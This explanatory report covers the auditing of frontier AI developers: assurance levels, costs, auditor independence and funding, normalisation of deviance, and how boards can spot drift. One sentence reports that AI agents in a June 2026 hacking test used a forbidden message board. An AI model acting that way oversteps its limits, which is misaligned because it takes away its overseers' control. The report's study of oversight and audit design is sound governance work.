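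An internal audit team could satisfy this part of the code without any outside auditor. The accord requires both an internal team and an outside auditor, and it also covers Meta, which refused to sign the code in 2025. But signatories use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission can fine developers that break the Act. A developer could meet most of the requirements of both the code and the accord with one audit team that reports to independent directors and hires outsiders for part of the work.

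### What outside auditors need

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that internal audit alone is not independent enough for outsiders to rely on. It recommends that outside auditors examine a developer as a whole, because testing one released model reveals little about how the company uses its unreleased models or makes decisions about safety. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that could do these audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have both experience of the work and an interest in demand for it.

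Their proposal has four levels of assurance. The costs are very rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can use | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | The model's answers and written reasoning, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Differences between the documents and what staff do, and anything the company hides |
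| 2. Moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some access to the model's internal workings, decision records, past incidents, interviews across the company | Problems in areas they did not sample, and long-running concealment |
| 3. High | Several years, several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Checks on the hardware itself, and inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

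Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They did not think the top two levels were feasible yet. An auditor needs at least level 2 to find out whether a company's safety staff are independent in practice. At level 1 auditors mostly take the company's word for how it makes decisions, while at level 2 they can read release checklists and records of the warnings that staff passed to senior managers.

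The lowest estimate may be too low, since METR used about $400,000 worth of AI services on its Hugging Face investigation, not counting anyone's time. But even several million dollars a year would be a small expense for a company as rich as Anthropic.

Auditors also need enough time and computing power, and the freedom to choose their own methods and widen the inquiry when they find something odd. If a company withholds material without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count that against it. The company can protect its secrets by having auditors work in its offices or on monitored computers, as long as it cannot watch the tests and later train its models to pass them.

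In October 2026, METR reported that outsiders testing OpenAI's internal monitoring had found a gap, which OpenAI then closed.

### Who pays the outside auditors

If developers pay their auditors, the fee should at least not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because an auditor may still soften a report to win the next contract. They suggest that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit, that staff wait before moving between auditor and developer, and that no single client provide too much of an auditor's income.

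A limit on income from one client would be hard to apply. In other industries, the usual limit is 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. A firm would need at least 11 clients to keep each one below 10%, and at least seven to keep each below 15%. Only six companies signed the accord, so a firm that audited only those six could not meet either limit.

Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign the auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat. If the six signatories each paid $2 million a year, the fund could buy two level 2 audits of each company at the lowest cost estimate. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards new payment models by the end of 2026, and for level 3 audits they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. They also propose a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial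 auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed. Non-profit evaluators that charge no fee avoid part of the problem, but they still depend on the company for access.

### How standards slip

An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its current rules may not notice that the rules, or people's idea of what is normal, have gradually changed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance after studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers knew that hot gas had eroded seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next flight easier to approve. The night before the launch, engineers warned that the cold could make the seals fail, but by then they had to prove that the launch was unsafe, and NASA went ahead.

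Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the conditions for this drift exist at frontier AI developers. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. Successful launches seem to prove that the tests were good enough. Some of what safety staff learn never reaches decision-makers, and outside overseers become too close to the companies or too dependent on them. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, even while a company completes every step of its safety process.

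Besides *Challenger*, they use the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Operators at Three Mile Island had got used to handling small faults informally, so the written procedures no longer matched what they did. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf, and the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers' concerns.

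The comparison is plausible. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI staff let a hacking test continue after finding its agents using a forbidden message board. But Barkett and colleagues admit that they cannot show that AI developers are drifting. All three of their cases ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often organisations under similar pressure avoid one. Safety researchers' resignations fit the theory, but they would also fit a company that hires many outspoken people. If a company can drift while following every procedure, its compliance is not evidence against the theory. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence against the theory, since the company stopped without requiring proof of a disaster.

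Barkett and colleagues propose a useful test. They expect a company that is learning to change its rules when it gets new safety information, and one that is drifting to loosen them when competitors move. Recent changes give mixed results. OpenAI tightened its rule for severe alerts after the Hugging Face break-in, which looks like learning. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to meet its full safety recommendations regardless of what its competitors did. That fits drift better, although Anthropic defended the change on safety grounds. OpenAI's rewrite of its framework in August is ambiguous, because evidence of a new danger arrived while the company was preparing a launch. Three changes are too few for a firm answer, which would require classifying every revision at several companies.

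An auditor can guard against slow drift in a company's policy by checking each launch against an old version of the policy as well as the current one. A launch that would have failed the policy of two years ago may still be justified, but executives should have to explain what the company has learned since then.

### Warning signs

A board can look for drift in a few records that a developer should already keep. Each sign of drift also has an innocent explanation, which the auditors should test before anyone draws a conclusion.

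| Warning sign | Record to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Objections never delay or change a launch | The log of objections and the executives' replies | Teams fix problems before anyone needs to object |
| Testers get less time | The dates when testers received the final model and finished their report | Better tools let them do the same work faster |
| Managers grant the same waiver again and again | The list of waivers, with reasons and end dates | The rule is out of date and needs an open revision |
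| Reports become milder before approval | The assessors' last draft beside the final text | An editor corrected an exaggeration |
| Safety posts stay empty or have only "acting" heads | The dates of departures and appointments | Few people can do the job |

The board can usually learn more from a change over time than from a single figure. If testers had 25 working days for one release and 12 for a similar release a year later, the board should ask what they left out. If the answer is that software now runs the same tests in half the time, the records should show as many attempts as before.

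People outside the company see much less. They can often tell when a post is empty, as when a seat on Anthropic's board stayed vacant for months in 2026, and they can see how closely one launch follows another. They rarely see objections, waivers or unpublished versions of reports. An outside auditor should therefore ask for all five records and report whether the company provided them.

Managers who know what the board counts can also make the figures look better without improving anything else. They might accept a few trivial objections, or abolish a rule so that nobody needs a waiver from it. Auditors can make this harder by choosing some cases at random and reading everything about them.

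### Twelve releases and five objections

Suppose an auditor finds that assessors formally objected to 5 of a developer's last 12 releases and that executives overruled them every time. Five objections are too few to show how willing the executives are to listen, even though the record looks bad.

If the executives accepted half of all objections, they would reject five in a row only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). If they accepted one in five, they would do so about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Five straight rejections are therefore good evidence that the executives don't accept most objections, but executives who occasionally accept one could easily have the same record as executives who never do.

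Waiting for more data would take too long. The executives would have to reject 14 objections in a row before the auditor could be fairly confident that they accept fewer than one in five (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.04). With five objections per 12 releases and one release every 110 days, that would take about ten years.

The auditor can learn more by reading the five cases. If the fault an assessor described later harmed users in two of them, the executives either misjudged the danger or knowingly accepted it, and their written reasons should show which. If no harm followed, they may have been right or merely lucky, and luck is harder to rule out when the objection concerned a rare catastrophe. The auditor should also check what "overruled" means in the log, because an executive who kept the launch date but restricted the model to a small group of users may have dealt with the objection.

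The auditor should also examine the seven releases that drew no objection. Suppose all five objections came during the first six releases. Only six of the 792 ways to pick five releases out of 12 fall entirely within the first six, so this would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, and something probably changed. Safety engineers in the product teams may have started fixing problems earlier, in which case there should be records of the repairs. Or the assessors may have decided that objecting was pointless. The auditor can ask them without their managers present, and can search early drafts of their reports for doubts that never became formal objections. If there are many such doubts, the board should worry more about the releases without objections than about the five that drew them.
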